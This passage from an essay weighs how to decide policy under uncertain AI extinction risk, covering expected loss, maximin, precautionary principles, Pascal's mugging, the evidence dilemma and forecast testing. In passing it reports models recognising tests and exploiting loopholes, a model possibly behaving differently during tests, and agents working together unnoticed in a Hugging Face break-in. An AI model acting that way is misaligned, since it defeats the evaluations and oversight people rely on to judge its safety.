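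This also makes the disagreement between experts somewhat less important. Another reader of Hanania's article thinks a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because either is far too high. In the example above, a measure that halved the risk would break even at 2% and save $850 billion at 17%. The two estimates would lead to different decisions only about measures that reduce the risk less or cost more.

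Forecasters rarely estimate how much a particular measure would reduce the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that policy needs conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if a government does something. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

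Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. The expert panel's figures of 2% and 10% differ by eight percentage points, but a law that slowed AI down might cut the risk by much less. Progress might be slow because AI turned out to be harder to build than expected, or because governments had learned to cooperate, and either could make the world safer in ways that a law alone might not. A forecast can also understate the benefit of restrictions. If governments restrict AI only after frightening incidents, restrictions and disasters will tend to appear together even if the restrictions work.

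### Planning for the worst outcome

Expected loss is of limited use if the probability of catastrophe could be anything from 1% to 25%. One alternative is maximin, which means ignoring probabilities and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table applies maximin to three policies, using illustrative figures that assume a 10% chance that advanced AI turns out to be catastrophic.

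| Policy | If AI is safe | If AI is catastrophic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Gain $5 trillion | Lose $50 trillion | Lose $0.5 trillion |
| Wait a year and find out which is true | Gain $4.5 trillion | Lose $0.5 trillion | Gain $4 trillion |
| Shut down permanently | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Someone who follows maximin chooses the shutdown, because its worst outcome is zero. They would choose it even if the risk were one in a billion and the gain were a cure for every disease. Someone who compares average outcomes waits a year, or goes ahead at once if the risk is below 1%.

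Few people would use maximin for everything, since it would stop them crossing the road to collect a prize. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), argues that it is reasonable under four conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees.
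- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- Those outcomes are realistic and not merely imaginable.

The first condition largely holds for AI because experts disagree widely, and extinction clearly meets the third. The fourth is debatable because every scenario includes steps supported by very little evidence. But RAND set out to show that AI could not be an extinction threat and was unable to rule it out, so extinction is more realistic than an arbitrary fear.

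A permanent shutdown fails the second condition. Vermeer makes essentially this point in Scientific American, writing that shutting everything down makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that they care a great deal. Less drastic measures meet the condition much more easily. Requiring a company to report its incidents or postpone a release by two months preserves nearly all the benefits, so Gardiner's principle could support those rules but not a shutdown.

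Maximin also assumes that the cautious option is safe. The expert panel put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progresses rapidly, and the chance of an AI-related one at 10%. Some catastrophes would therefore happen without AI, and AI might have helped to prevent a few of them. If a shutdown could also end in a pandemic that kills most people, maximin no longer clearly favours a shutdown.

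### Sunstein's two warnings

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised precautionary rules, but he supports a narrow one. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when the worst case is a catastrophe and regulators can't reliably estimate its probability, they should take special measures against it. They should also look for the cheapest effective measures and use whatever they know about the probability.

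He warns that a vivid outcome makes people forget to ask how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk. For the loss of $20, the typical answer was $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. For a painful electric shock, it was $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%. The end of humanity is more frightening than an electric shock, so readers of an extinction scenario may barely notice whether its author gives any reason to think it likely.

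This warning is about how people react to vivid dangers, not how likely those dangers are. A vivid danger can also be a likely one. Judging risks by how vivid they are can also lead people to ignore those that are hard to picture, such as the slow loss of influence over governments.

Sunstein also warns that precautions carry their own risks. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution, because coal replaced much of the nuclear power. A principle that forbids anything with a possible catastrophic outcome would have forbidden both the reactors and, because of climate change, the coal. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein concludes that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because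 there are risks on every side. Strict rules on AI could likewise delay medicines or deprive defenders of useful tools, and an assessment of those rules should include these losses.

### Pascal's mugging

Judging a choice by its average outcome can also mislead, if the stakes are large enough. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway. He promises to return the next day with something worth far more, which he will obtain by magic. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. If the wallet contains $100 and Pascal puts the chance of honesty at one in a trillion, any promise worth more than $100 trillion makes the deal look good on average. Pascal hands over the wallet. Anyone could exploit a person who reasons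 this way by promising a large enough reward.

Most of the worst-case argument does not work this way, though critics sometimes say it does. Hubinger thinks the chance is above 10%, and people routinely insure their houses against fires that have far less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. Someone who thinks Hubinger's figure is much too high disagrees with him about the evidence, not about how to handle tiny probabilities.

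The comparison is fairer when the reduction in risk is tiny. American regulators value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the deaths of all 8.2 billion people alive would be a loss of $82,000 trillion, and a $100 billion measure would be worth its cost if it cut the probability of extinction by about one in 800,000. If we also count trillions of trillions of possible future people, a cut of one in a quadrillion could justify almost any expense. Nobody can estimate effects that small, or even tell whether a measure would lower the risk by that much or raise it, for instance by driving researchers to a less careful company. The huge stakes apply equally to both possibilities, so they give no reason to prefer the measure to its opposite.

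An advocate can avoid this problem by explaining how a measure would work and showing that its effect is large enough for others to examine. A rule requiring developers to stop their tests after an unexplained outage meets this standard, since it might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Vermeer concludes that we shouldn't give up AI's benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe", even if that catastrophe is extinction. The usual reply is that uncertainty matters less than whether people can recover from a mistake, and a country can repeal an AI law that is too strict, while extinction is permanent.

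The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks disaster is almost certain, relies on the premise that people can repair the damage and try again after an ordinary security failure, but would get no second chance with superintelligence. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known optimists, expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up with each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared the two men's arguments and found no conflict of values, because both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

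If Yampolskiy is right, there is a case for acting early, but not necessarily for a permanent ban. In the table of three policies, waiting a year is valuable because people use the time to find out whether AI is dangerous, and can still go ahead if it is not. If they learned nothing, they would pay $0.5 trillion and face the same choice a year later. Delay is therefore most valuable when people use the time for research, inspections or repairs.

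Caution can also cause irreversible losses. Patients can die while waiting for a drug, and a temporary rule can become permanent once companies or officials benefit from it. Measures that people can undo quickly are the easiest to defend. In August 2026, according to Gulf News, OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks and then resumed it under tighter controls, so the company lost only two weeks if there was no danger.

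Governments face a version of this choice between acting too early and waiting too long, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". It arises because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to interpret. For example, newer models had come out before Active Site's laboratory trial finished. Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

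In 2025, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. They did not treat the lack of proof of danger as evidence of safety. That was sensible, since the burden of the safeguards was small compared with the harm of an epidemic, and the companies could remove them later.

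Governments can do something similar with "if-then" commitments. A developer or regulator decides in advance which test result will trigger which precaution. For instance, a model that can break into a well-defended network might go only to vetted users. The precaution then imposes a burden only if the ability appears, and the threshold is set before anyone has a product to sell. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to choose the threshold with little evidence, and a model that behaves differently during tests might never trigger it.

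### Could anything prove the pessimists wrong?

Another complaint is that the scenarios cannot be falsified, because if no disaster has happened, pessimists can say that it is still to come. A forecast of extinction could not be confirmed either, since nobody would survive to observe it.

How much this applies depends on the forecast. Suppose someone finds Williams's 70% within three years and a rival estimate of 1% equally believable. Williams's forecast implies a 30% chance that everyone is alive in September 2029, and the rival's implies 99%. If everyone is alive then, the person's confidence in Williams's forecast should fall from 50% to about 23%. Hubinger's forecast is much harder to test. If we treat it as exactly 10%, compare it with the same 1% rival, and nothing happens for ten years, confidence in it should fall only from 50% to 48%. Both a moderate estimate of a rare event and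 an estimate near zero can remain plausible after decades in which the event doesn't happen.

Even Williams's forecast is hard to score, because it applies only if AI goes unregulated. The EU already regulates large models, so he could say in 2029 that this condition was never met. A forecaster who wants to be held to such a prediction has to say beforehand how much regulation would cancel it.

The complaint that nobody can disprove a worst-case scenario also matters less when making a decision than when judging a scientific theory. Engineers plan for the failure of dams that have never failed, and they would not stop because nobody can disprove that a dam might fail. The claim that advanced AI will stay under control is no easier to test in advance. But the complaint does count against people who present a scenario as established, or who treat every incident as confirming it and no amount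 of good behaviour as evidence against it.

Evidence can still bear on the separate steps. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. When optimists and pessimists contradicted each other, about 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and people often leave their values unstated, although the researchers tried to reconstruct what speakers had taken for granted. If the pattern is real, experiments and experience should be able to settle much of the dispute.

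Some of that experience is already changing people's minds, in both directions. The beginners in Active Site's laboratory did much worse than experts had predicted, which should have made people less worried about that step. The Hugging Face break-in should have made them more worried that developers would not notice agents working together.

Forecasts of smaller disasters could provide a further test. The expert panel gave a 62% chance that an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. That implies a chance of roughly 31% by 2035, which can be scored when that year arrives. The next questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030. If the forecasters who prove accurate about such harms also share a view about extinction, there will be more reason than now to listen to them.
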